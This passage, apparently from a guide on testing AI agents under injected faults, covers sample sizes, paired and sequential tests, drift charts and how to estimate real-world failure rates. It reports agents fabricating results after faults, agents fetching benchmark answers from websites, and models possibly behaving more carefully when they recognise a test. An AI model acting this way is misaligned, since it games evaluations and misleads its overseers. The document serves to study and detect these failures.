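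Published advice can make these numbers look smaller by counting a pass through the whole benchmark as one run. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of two percentage points with 80% power takes nine such runs per agent, or 4,500 attempts at a task. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts.

### When no run fails

If a team runs a fault test 50 times and sees no silent corruption, the usual formula for the standard error (the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one) gives zero. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this does not prove the true failure rate is zero.

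A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be without making the result very surprising. If the agent fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, an agent with no failures in 50 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 6%. It takes about 150 runs without a failure to rule out a 2% rate, and about 300 to rule out 1%. The rule assumes independent runs, so replaying one lucky recorded response 300 times doesn't rule out a 1% failure rate.

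### The same tasks and the same faults

A comparison of two versions of an agent is more precise if both attempt the same tasks under the same faults, because differences in task difficulty then cannot be mistaken for differences between the versions.

For example, suppose a team runs each version once on 200 combinations of task and fault:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
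| **Old version passes** | 165 | 15 |
| **Old version fails** | 5 | 15 |

The pass rate has fallen from 90% to 85%. If the team treats the two sets of results as unrelated, a fall this large would happen by chance about 6.5% of the time, just above the 5% limit. McNemar's test instead uses only the 20 combinations on which the versions disagree, because the 180 on which they agree don't show which is better. The old version passed 15 of those 20 and the new version passed the other 5. If the versions were equally good, each would pass about half, and a split at least this bad for the new version would occur only 2.1% of the time. That is under the 5% limit, so the paired test detects a regression that the unpaired comparison misses.

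This works only if the injector ties each fault to a particular call, so that both versions face the same one.

When each task has several runs, the simplest method is to average each task's runs and then compare the averages task by task. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of five tasks, but one task, with an advantage of 0.300, accounted for the whole lead. Each configuration was then run three more times, and the repeats were reduced to one score per task. That left five pairs to compare rather than fifteen, because repeating a task does not add a pair.

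### More runs or more tasks

Whether repeated runs are enough depends on what the team wants to know. It may want to know whether the agent has become worse at the tasks in the suite, or at tasks of this kind in general, including ones nobody has written yet.

If the suite has M tasks with N runs each, the variance of its average score as an estimate for all tasks of this kind is

(τ² + σ²/N) / M.

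Here τ² measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and σ² is the average variance between runs of the same task. If the estimate covers only the tasks in the suite, τ² drops out. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding runs per task reduces only σ²/N.

The table shows standard errors, in percentage points, for two ways to use 200 runs, assuming the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

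| Design | For the tasks in the suite | For all tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 10 runs each | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 2.9 | 3.5 |

For an overall score, adding tasks is at least as good as adding runs, if somebody has time to write the tasks. Repeated runs are still needed to find out which task has got worse.

A common mistake is to count every run as a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found that this made the standard error 2.9 times too small. Miller found a similar factor of 3.05 in a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), summarizing recent work, says that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles both pairing and grouped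 runs.

A precise result is also easy to read too broadly. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on 104 booking tasks before and after further training. They report scores of 53.4% and 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points, but a standard error of only 1.1 points for the difference. Treating the scores as independent would give a standard error of 4.8 points. Pairing the scores by task explains some of the reduction, but judging by the published scores, variation between runs alone would also produce an error of 1.1 points. That figure therefore applies only to those 104 tasks. The uncertainty for booking tasks in general is larger, because training raised scores on some tasks and lowered them on others.

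For a gate, the right question is usually the narrower one of whether an edit broke the existing tests. A team asking only that can leave τ² out, but it should not then promise customers the same result on new requests.

### Many tests at once

If a team runs 50 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

A gate that blocks a release whenever any test fails would therefore block almost every harmless change.

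Bhardwaj uses the Holm correction. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if nothing has changed. The team sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the suite at or below 5%, but it makes each test less sensitive. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% at the strictest limit, a team needs about 478 runs per version instead of 214.

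Basing the verdict on the whole suite usually takes fewer runs than judging each task separately. The individual results can then help decide which tasks to investigate. In the Qwen comparison, 164 of 507 tasks changed by more than their 95% margin of error. About 25 would have done so by chance if the training had had no effect. Most of the 164 changes are probably real, but the list alone does not show which.

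The same problem arises when a team tests one edit after another. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied agents that improve their own prompts and keep every edit that raises the score on 40 school mathematics problems, then checked each edit on 120 other problems. With two small Qwen models, between 30% and 42% of the accepted edits brought no improvement, and 10% to 33% made the agent worse. A developer who tries many versions of a prompt on one small suite and keeps the best does the same thing by hand.

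### Three verdicts and early stopping

A test with too few runs should be able to end without a verdict. Bhardwaj's software, AgentAssay, calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate and compares it with a required minimum. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and a person decides whether to release the change.

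If the minimum is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs, the verdict depends on how many runs there were:

| Runs | Confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

Bhardwaj's rule for comparing two versions reports a regression only if the measured fall is statistically significant and at least δ, the smallest loss the team cares about. If δ is 10 points and the true fall is exactly 10 points, the measured fall will be smaller than 10 points about half the time, so the rule will miss about half of such regressions however many runs the team does. This contradicts the paper's claim that the number of runs from its formula will detect a true fall of δ with the chosen power. The team can avoid the problem by requiring a smaller measured fall than the one it used to plan the test.

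A fixed number of runs is also wasteful when the answer is obvious early. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test updates the evidence after every run and stops when it is strong enough. To decide between a pass rate of 90% and one of 80%, the team starts with a ratio of 1 and changes it as follows:

- after a pass, multiply by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89;
- after a failure, multiply by 0.2/0.1 = 2;
- if the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18, report a regression;
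- if it falls to 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105, accept the new version.

Here is a short sequence for a badly damaged agent:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 11.2 | 22.5 |

The test stops after eight runs. An agent that never fails needs 20 passes to be accepted, and each failure cancels about six passes.

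Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs if the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half of the 101 that a fixed test needs. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives 52 and 34, but the second figure does not follow from the paper's formula.) The average rises to about 80 if the true rate is near 85%, and a single test can need many more runs, so teams usually set a maximum. Bhardwaj recommends 30 runs per scenario, which is too few for small regressions. With 30 runs and a known old rate, a fixed test would detect a fall from 90% to 80% only about 39% of the time.

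Stopping early is safe only with a test designed for it. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) shows that repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value and acting as soon as it crosses the threshold does not control the error rate. If the team keeps checking, chance alone will eventually push the p-value across the threshold.

ZayxShawn's method combines early stopping with pairing in a kind of bet, and the team doesn't need to know the old pass rate. For a regression test, the team would start with a stake of 1 and run both versions on the same task and fault. The stake grows by half if only the old version passes, shrinks by half if only the new one passes, and otherwise stays the same. If the new version is no worse, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the team checks it. Eight losses in a row for the new version would be enough to reach 20.

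In ZayxShawn's own experiment, where the bet was on improvement, the method accepted the one useful edit in all five repetitions with each model and accepted no other edits. The mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust the method than five correct decisions, which are weak evidence on their own because a method that was wrong 45% of the time would still get all five right about once in 20 attempts.

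That guarantee covers only the decision to stop. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses a similar test to certify that an agent is reliable. In one trial, a simulated agent was certified on its 14th task and stayed certified through 340 consecutive failures. A team therefore has to start a new test after each change.

### AgentAssay's claimed savings

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay in 7,605 runs with five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3, Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4. The agents worked on online shopping, customer support and programming. The main comparison used four of the models and reported these averages:

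| Method | New runs per check | Cost per check | Reported "power" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Sequential test with behavioral fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| Full system with recorded trajectories | 0 | $0 | 94% |

The agents passed every run in this comparison, and Bhardwaj did not introduce any regressions, so the experiment can't show how well any of the methods detects one. The perfect pass rate also explains why the sequential test always stopped after 22 runs. The 78% reduction in runs applies to an agent that never fails, and for an agent that passes 90% of the time it would be closer to half.

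The repetitions are also weaker evidence than independent ones would be, because many must have reused the same runs. Repeating the 100-run test 25 times for each of ten pairs of model and scenario would take 25,000 runs, more than three times the study's total.

The full system costs nothing because it analyzes existing trajectories. A team can check these against a new rule, such as one requiring the customer's agreement before the agent changes a booking. But old trajectories, like replayed incidents, can't show how the agent will respond to a new prompt. Bhardwaj's paper states in its section on recorded trajectories that the new version needs live runs, but still reports a headline saving of 100%.

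Recordings can replace the runs of the old version. With 1,000 recordings, a team would need about 115 new runs to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, instead of 214 runs of each version. The team should still run the old version a few times on the same day, in case the provider has updated the model since the recordings.

A fingerprint is a list of 14 numbers that describe a trajectory, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. AgentAssay compares the average fingerprints of two versions and reports a change if they differ by more than chance would explain. The 86% is the share of comparisons in which it reported a change. Every run still passed, so a gate that blocked those changes would have blocked versions with a 100% pass rate.

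A change in behavior can be an improvement. If the flight agent starts to reread each reservation before confirming it, its fingerprint will show an extra tool call and a higher cost, but the agent will catch more false reports of success. Silent corruption, meanwhile, can leave the fingerprint unchanged, because an agent that accepts a false 13:00 departure may make the same calls, in the same order, as one that received a true one. A changed fingerprint is a good reason to read some trajectories, but it should not block a release by itself.

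### What the runs cost

Testing 50 scenarios 100 times each takes 5,000 runs. Bhardwaj assumes a price of $5 to $15 per run for complex agents, which brings the total to $25,000 to $75,000. The runs in the AgentAssay comparison averaged about a third of a cent, and Bhardwaj assumes $0.15 per run for another example in the paper. The table applies these assumed prices to several plans for the same 50 scenarios.

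| Plan | Runs | At $0.15 | At $5 | At $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version only, 100 runs per scenario | 5,000 | $750 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Both versions, 100 runs per scenario | 10,000 | $1,500 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Both versions, 25 runs per scenario | 2,500 | $375 | $12,500 | $37,500 |
| Both versions, 5 runs per scenario | 500 | $75 | $2,500 | $7,500 |

The smallest plan gives 250 runs per version, enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80% in the suite-wide average. The larger plan, with 25 runs per scenario, gives 1,250 runs per version, enough to detect a rise in silent corruption from 2% to 4%. A team can therefore use the smallest plan for most edits and the larger one before a release or a change of model.

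Five runs are too few to judge a single scenario. If an agent's pass rate on refunds drops from 98% to 80%, it will fail two or more of five runs only 26% of the time, and the average across the suite's 50 scenarios will fall by less than half a percentage point. The scenarios in which a mistake would be most expensive need more runs. With 50 runs of the refund test, the agent would fail four or more 99% of the time after such a drop, and less than 2% of the time if its pass rate were still 98%. If the team picks a scenario for closer testing because it did badly in the first five runs, it should leave those five out of the new count, since some of the 50 scenarios will do badly by chance in any round of testing.

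## Tracking failure rates over time

To find out whether an agent has been getting slightly worse for six months, or how many customers it is likely to mislead this week, a team has to record the same failure rates after every version and relate them to production. Comparing two versions only shows whether one change did harm. The AWS guide *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends tracking the pass rate of failure tests over time. A pass rate isn't enough on its own, because it would stay the same if ten failures that the agent reported became ten silent corruptions.

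### Five rates and their denominators

| Rate | Runs to count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Silent corruption | The answer or stored data is wrong and the user gets no warning | Runs in which the fault fired |
| Honest failure | The agent reports that it could not finish and leaves no wrong data behind | Runs in which the fault fired |
| Recovery | The end state and the agent's report are both correct | Runs in which the fault fired |
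| Repeated effects | The agent or harness makes the same booking, payment or other change more than once | Runs in which the fault hit a call that writes data |
| False alarms | The agent questions or rejects a correct result | Clean runs |

Runs that crash or hit a step limit need to be tracked separately. Repeated effects are also tracked separately from other outcomes because an agent can recover from a lost reply and correctly report that a refund went through, but still have paid it twice.

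Calling a tool again does not necessarily repeat its effect. In Kraishan's trials, agents called the same tool three or more times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the fault type, but did so with the same arguments after only 0.8% to 1.8%. A count of repeated effects should therefore come from the system that stores the data.

False alarms also need to be counted carefully, because tools sometimes fail even when no fault is injected. Kraishan excluded clean runs from the false-alarm count if the tool had returned a genuine error, such as a failed login. Agents reported 90% of those errors, and counting these correct reports as false alarms would have penalized the agents.

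The choice of denominator for a failure rate can change which version of an agent appears more reliable. In this invented example, a team runs two versions of the flight agent 200 times each with the false 13:00 departure time.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 200 | 200 |
| Runs in which the fault fired | 160 | 120 |
| Of these, runs the agent completed | 136 | 120 |
| Silent corruptions | 32 | 27 |
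| Silent corruption, all runs | 16.0% | 13.5% |
| Silent corruption, fault fired | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Silent corruption, fault fired and run completed | 23.5% | 22.5% |

The new version does better across all runs only because it searches less often and so encounters the fault less often. It does better on completed runs only because the old version's 24 crashes shrank its denominator. When the fault fires, the new version misleads customers more often, though differences this small would need far more runs to be convincing. The rate among runs where the fault fired best measures how the agent handles the fault, but a team should store all the counts so that it can calculate the other rates.

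Published studies use different denominators to calculate rates. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, calculates task success from all runs but behavior only from runs that encountered the fault. *When Tools Lie* (2026), which tests agents on mathematics, excludes runs that ended without a submitted answer. It reports a score of 100% on clean problems for one model, Haiku, because all 28 submitted answers were correct. Three more clean runs ended without an answer, and counting them as failures would lower the score to 90.3%.

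A failure rate can be much higher when it is calculated only from runs in which the fault changed the result. Kaynar and colleagues report a 38.3% fabrication rate for truncated data, or 124 of 324 runs, but the fault changed the result in only 223 of those runs. If all 124 fabrications came from those 223 runs, the rate among them was 56%.

### What to store with each result

A rate from March and a rate from June are comparable only if the team knows what changed in between. Each result therefore needs a record of:

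- the exact model version and its settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort;
- the full prompt;
- the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, and the version of each service;
- the version of the harness code;
- the version of the suite, including the tasks, the faults, the injector and its random seeds;
- the judge's model, instructions and grading criteria.

The simulated customer is also part of the suite, though it is easy to forget. A more talkative one might mention the 11 o'clock limit twice and give the agent a second chance to notice a mistake. *SSCBench* names the model that played its customers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at temperature zero with reasoning switched off, and the exact version of the τ-bench code. Dip and colleagues identified their code by a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character, and their software would not start a run if the hash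 had changed.

Teams should also keep the trajectories and the individual outcomes, since definitions change. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public comparison of 15 agents, measures among other things how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. Its researchers found that their formula gave zero to any task on which the runs were not unanimous. The corrected formula is

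consistency = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that solves a task in four runs out of five used to score 0 and now scores 0.36, although its behavior is the same. The researchers could fix this by recalculating. They also found that their harness lacked a component for reading spreadsheets, so agents had failed every task with an .xlsx file. That repair required new runs. Someone who had only the scores could have mistaken either correction for an improvement in the agents.

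### When several things change at once

Suppose a release has a new model, a new prompt and a new judge, and the rate of silent corruption rises from 4% to 12%. The cheapest first step is to let the new judge grade the old version's saved trajectories. If the old version now gets 12% as well, the judge accounts for the rise. If it still gets 4%, the team can run all four combinations of model and prompt:

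| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 4% |
| New model | 5% | 12% |

Here neither change does much harm alone. A team that tested each change separately on the old version would have found almost no harm. Perhaps the new model takes an instruction to be brief literally and leaves out its warnings.

Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, because ten changes have 1,024 combinations. A team can instead bisect the changes by applying half of them, testing, and continuing with whichever half contains the problem. Ten changes take about four rounds. This works only if a single change is responsible and each round has enough runs for a clear answer. Distinguishing a 12% failure rate from a 4% one takes about 190 runs per version by the formula in the previous section. Releasing changes one at a time avoids most of this work.

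### Slow drift

An agent can also get worse so gradually that no release looks worse than the one before. Factories have the same problem with machines that wear out, and they use control charts to detect it. A Shewhart chart, the classic kind, plots one measurement at a time and raises an alarm when a point is more than three standard deviations from the normal level.

Suppose a team runs its fault tests 500 times per release, and silent corruption normally occurs in 4% of runs, or 20. The standard deviation is

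√(500 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 4.4 runs,

so the alarm limit is about 20 + 3 × 4.4 ≈ 33 runs.

A CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum") adds up small excesses instead of judging each point separately. E. S. Page proposed the method in 1954, and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the usual formula:

Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − μ₀ − K).

Xᵢ is the count for release i, and μ₀ is the normal count, here 20. K is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. The running total U starts at zero, and the chart signals an alarm when U reaches a threshold H. Common choices are about half a standard deviation for K and four or five standard deviations for H, so this team uses K = 2 and H = 18. Each release adds its count minus 22 to U.

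| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent corruptions in 500 runs | 20 | 22 | 21 | 24 | 23 | 26 | 25 | 28 | 27 |
| U | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 16 | 21 |

The number of silent corruptions never rises by more than three from one release to the next, and chance alone would produce a rise that large about a third of the time. Every count is below the Shewhart limit. Comparing release 9 directly with release 1 is also inconclusive, since a gap of seven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. But U passes 18 at release 9. It was last at zero at release 3, so the team should first check what changed in release 4.

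If the true rate rose to 4.9% and stayed there, this CUSUM chart would take about 8 releases on average to signal an alarm, and the Shewhart chart about 30. The CUSUM chart would raise a false alarm roughly once in 200 releases. The SAS statistics software manual *XCHART Statement* also recommends CUSUM for shifts of half to two standard deviations. Both charts detect large jumps easily, and a sudden rise to 10% would set off both at once.

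*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compares a CUSUM chart with a Shewhart chart on real maintenance records for escalators. By the 16th observation, the CUSUM value had passed 5.5, which would trigger an alarm even at a threshold that allows only one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart never signaled an alarm, even when set to allow one false alarm every 50 observations.

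The weak point of CUSUM is the baseline, because the chart adds up an error in μ₀ just as it adds up real drift. A baseline measured from 500 runs has a standard error of 4.4 runs. If the baseline is too low by that amount, the chart will signal an alarm after about eight releases even if nothing has changed. With 5,000 baseline runs, the standard error shrinks to 1.4 runs per release, which K can offset. The team also has to start a new chart whenever it changes the suite or the judge. Because the suite repeats the same tasks, the counts may vary less than the formula above assumes, so it is better to measure the standard deviation by repeating the suite on an unchanged agent.

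The judge can drift as well. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on randomly chosen cases. For example, clinicians might find more and more medical notes without follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay the same. The same method applies to agents if people review a random sample of runs from each release. Disagreement may also rise because the agent or the mix of cases has changed, even if the judge has not.

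### From injected faults to a real-world rate

Test results show how often an agent fails once a fault has occurred. To estimate how often customers receive wrong information, a team also needs to know how common each fault is:

real-world rate = Σ (frequency of fault × silent corruption rate given that fault) + share of tasks without a fault × silent corruption rate in clean runs.

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a month and 1,000 of them encounter a fault. The mix of faults in this example comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the Princeton tracker. In that study, 30% of injected faults are timeouts and 5% are truncated results. The rates of silent corruption are Kaynar and colleagues' fabrication rates, averaged over their four models.

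| Fault | Tasks affected | Silent corruption given the fault | Expected silent corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 300 | 14.7% | 44 |
| Network error | 150 | 13.9% | 21 |
| Truncated result | 50 | 38.3% | 19 |
| Malformed result | 30 | 16.4% | 5 |

Timeouts cause more than twice as many silent corruptions as truncated results because they are six times as common, although each truncated result is much more likely to cause one. Halving the harm from timeouts would prevent 22 cases a month, compared with about 10 for truncation. Retrying may also fix brief timeouts with little extra work. The four faults together cause about 89 silent corruptions, or 0.9% of all tasks. The other 470 faults, mostly server errors and rate limits, would add to that total.

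The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The mix of faults is right. Rabanser and colleagues say that theirs reflects common production failures, but they give no data for it. Truncated results would do as much harm as timeouts if they were 38% as common, rather than 17%.
- Real faults last as long and distort as much as the injected ones.
- The tasks and the agent resemble those in the test.
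- Each task meets at most one fault.
- Clean runs cause no silent corruption. If 1% of the 9,000 tasks without a fault ended in it, that would add 90 cases and double the total.

A team can replace fault frequencies taken from other sources with counts from its own logs, but those counts will be biased. Timeouts appear in the log, whereas a truncated result looks like any other successful call. The team is therefore most likely to undercount the faults that do the most harm per occurrence. To correct for this, it can compare a random sample of tool results with the source data.

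### Eight weeks of silent failures in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures in a personal-assistant agent that Wu runs in production. The agent has about 40 scheduled jobs, which collect information and send summaries by WhatsApp and Discord. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automated indicator still showed no problem. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks.

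A person found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the agent's output and noticing, for example, that a summary seemed shallow or had not arrived. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to read output as a user would, and this continued to find more failures than the automated checks did. Unit tests found almost none, partly because any failure they caught never became a silent incident.

The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In the shortest case, the agent saved notes in a file that the surrounding software used as a control file. The software then instructed the model to answer every message with a fixed code, which another component removed before delivery, so the user received nothing. In the longest case, the operating system blocked a backup job from accessing an external disk. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, which returned empty output that looked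 normal.

One incident shows how an obvious fault can become hard to detect. A malformed character in scraped text cut a request short, and the server returned an explicit error. A logging function then wrote the error messages into the same stream as the data. A later model call, asked to find patterns in that data, produced a confident report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent it to the user. (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models.) A test that injected the same error directly into the agent's conversation would have missed this, because the problem was how the harness passed the error on.

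Wu also examined whether the checks in place at the time could have caught the first 15 incidents. They could not have fully caught any, but would have given a partial warning of two. Twelve of the incidents were of a kind that nobody had thought to check for. For 13 of the 15, the checks added afterwards would block at least half of the possible repeats.

The problems that returned were ones Wu had repaired only where they first appeared. A missing import statement, fixed in one script, came back in eight others two days later when an automated tool made the same mistake in each. Problems did not return if Wu had written a scan of the entire codebase for them, although some scans were only weeks old when the study ended. The checks could also fail silently, and 67 of them had run no code for months. Wu discovered this by deliberately injecting a fault and seeing that a new check did not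 react.

The study covers one system with one unusually attentive owner, so the 70% may not hold elsewhere. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system and write the paper, classified the incidents without outside reviewers. The study omits failures that nobody had noticed by June, so the true durations may be longer.

### Whether the test rates can be trusted

Wu's incidents support a common objection to fault injection, that injected faults may not resemble real ones. Several of the 22 incidents did not start with a bad tool result. In one, a new job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. But the individual faults that testers inject do occur. When Dip and colleagues asked 14 public research databases for more records per page than they allow, six returned a shortened list without an error, a fault listed in fault catalogs as a truncated result. The mix of faults in a test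 suite is harder to justify. AWS advises turning each production incident into a test and reviewing the scenarios every quarter. A team can also count, as Wu did, how many new incidents were of a kind its suite already covered. If few were, the suite is a poor sample of real failures.

A model may also recognize that it is in a test and behave more carefully than it would with a customer. The Princeton researchers found that their harness gave agents file paths containing the name of the benchmark, GAIA, a set of general research tasks. They also found many cases in which an agent went straight to a website with the benchmark's answers. They removed the name from the paths and blocked the sites. These findings show that a test can contain clues that it is a test, but not that the clues changed how agents handled faults. In fault tests, the injected errors should match the real service's errors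 word for word, and the customers and dates should be believable. A model may still notice the test, so the team should also compare the test's failure rates with those in a sample of production runs that people have reviewed. If the same fault leads to silent corruption much more often in production, the test is too easy, whether or not the model recognized it.

Developers may tune the agent to the suite without meaning to. SilentGuard, the safeguard by Dip and colleagues, let through far more wrong answers on new types of fault than on those it was designed for. The researchers could measure that gap because they had frozen the code before the planned runs and tested each version only on tasks they had not used to design it. A team can do the same by hiding some faults from the developers and tracking the failure rate on those faults separately. If the rate falls for the familiar faults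 but not for the hidden ones, the developers have tuned the agent to the suite. A hidden fault that developers have used to debug the agent no longer counts as hidden and needs to be replaced.

### Successive models and saturated tests

A suite also stops being informative when every version passes it. The Princeton study, the broadest test of whether newer models are more reliable, ran into this problem. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench airline tasks with verified answer keys, five times each. In further runs, the researchers injected faults, reworded requests and changed data formats. The overall reliability score averages measures of how consistent the agent is, how well its stated confidence predicts success, and how well it withstands these disturbances.

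Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

This narrow range is partly due to how the score works. An agent that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent, so the least accurate agent gets 0.80 for consistency of outcome, close to the 0.83 of the agent ranked first overall. The score for faults is the success rate with faults divided by the success rate without them, capped at 1. An agent that seldom succeeds has few successes to lose, and the least accurate agent gets 1.00, as do seven others. The finding that reliability lags behind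 accuracy may well be right, but this score would understate progress by an agent that went from failing consistently to succeeding most of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that resistance to faults has largely reached its ceiling, while noting that their faults cover only a small part of what agents meet. Their injector was also much milder than it appears. It selects 20% of calls for a fault, but according to the published code it then retries the call itself up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault in only

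0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2.1%

of calls. Nine in ten of those faults are explicit errors, so about one call in 500 returns a quiet fault. Near-perfect scores under these conditions are compatible with the very low completion rates under quiet faults in ToolMaze.

Saturation is not a problem in a regression suite, but a suite meant to show improvement has to get harder as agents improve, and quiet faults are the obvious ones to add first. A team can check whether a suite still separates good agents from bad ones by running it on an old version of the agent known to be worse. If the old version scores as well as the new one, the suite needs harder faults or a different scoring method.

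## Running the tests as part of engineering infrastructure

A broken task in a release pipeline stops other people's work until somebody repairs it, whereas a researcher who finds one in a benchmark can leave it out of the results. A team that runs fault tests after every change therefore has to decide who maintains them, how much they may cost, and who may release a change that has failed one.

### Owners, versions and budgets

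After trying several arrangements, Anthropic gave dedicated teams responsibility for the testing software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks and run the tests. AWS recommends a named owner for each category of failure: broken components, faulty coordination between agents, and changes in the business around them, such as a delayed approval. Neither company supports its approach with measurements.

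Much of the work of owning a test suite is repairing the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the answer key had more decimal places. After Anthropic fixed such errors and switched to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. A pipeline gate that relied on the original tests would have blocked good versions of the agent.

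A release also needs a single version number that covers everything the team records with each test result, such as the prompt and the tools. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also lists runtime images (the packaged software environment), permissions and approval policies. If a team goes back to last week's prompt but keeps this week's tool descriptions, it is running a combination nobody has tested.

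The budget determines how often each test can run. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five coding harnesses averaged between 2.8 and 34 commits a day. The 900-run fault suite described earlier costs $135 at an assumed $0.15 per run. Running it on every commit, at 34 commits a day, would cost about $1.7 million a year, while running it nightly would cost about $49,000. It therefore makes sense to run more expensive tests less often.

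### Four tiers of tests

The table shows a possible plan for the flight agent. The times assume that 20 live runs take place at once and last a little over a minute each.

| Tier | When it runs | Time | Model cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness tests with recorded model outputs | Every commit | Seconds | None | How the real model reacts |
| Small live suite, 200 runs | Changes to prompts or tools | 15 minutes | $30 | Quiet faults and slight declines |
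| Full fault suite, 900 runs | Every night and before a release | 1 hour | $135 | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Gradual release | After the other tests | Days | Normal running costs | Rare errors that customers don't notice |

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, timed 225 tests that check parts of a food-ordering agent's harness, such as price calculation and allergen warnings, without running a model. The full suite takes 2.39 seconds, whereas one live conversation takes a median of 73 seconds.

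The tests are grouped by component, and a decline in any group blocks the merge. When the researchers disabled one component at a time, the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points in six of seven cases, but the matching group's pass rate fell by 25 to 91 points.

These tests did much worse on mistakes that nobody had planned. A change to the rule that customers must confirm an order made the agent ignore about half of all confirmations. The suite had no tests for that component, so it was human reviewers who found the problem, though the suite did list the component as "uncovered" instead of giving it a perfect score. The researchers also put two old bugs back into the code, and no test failed. They also point out that such a suite detects changes, not errors, so if the agent already did something wrong when the team recorded the baseline, the gate will treat that behavior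 as correct.

For the small live suite, Anthropic's guide for teams that use Claude Code recommends 20 to 50 real tasks, run on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's instructions. In its example, a developer shortens the instructions and deletes a line that forbids logging the contents of responses. A policy script still passes because it only looks for fields labeled as personal data, but another check finds a customer's name and phone number in a free-text field and blocks the merge. The task comes from a real change at an insurer, but the failure is hypothetical.

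The guide's sample program runs each test once and requires all of them to pass. If the suite has 50 tests and an unchanged agent passes each one 98% of the time, this requirement blocks about 64% of harmless changes. The guide suggests that a lower threshold may be acceptable for a suite of this size. Rerunning failed tests would also reduce the number of harmless changes blocked, and would let fewer real failures through than lowering the threshold.

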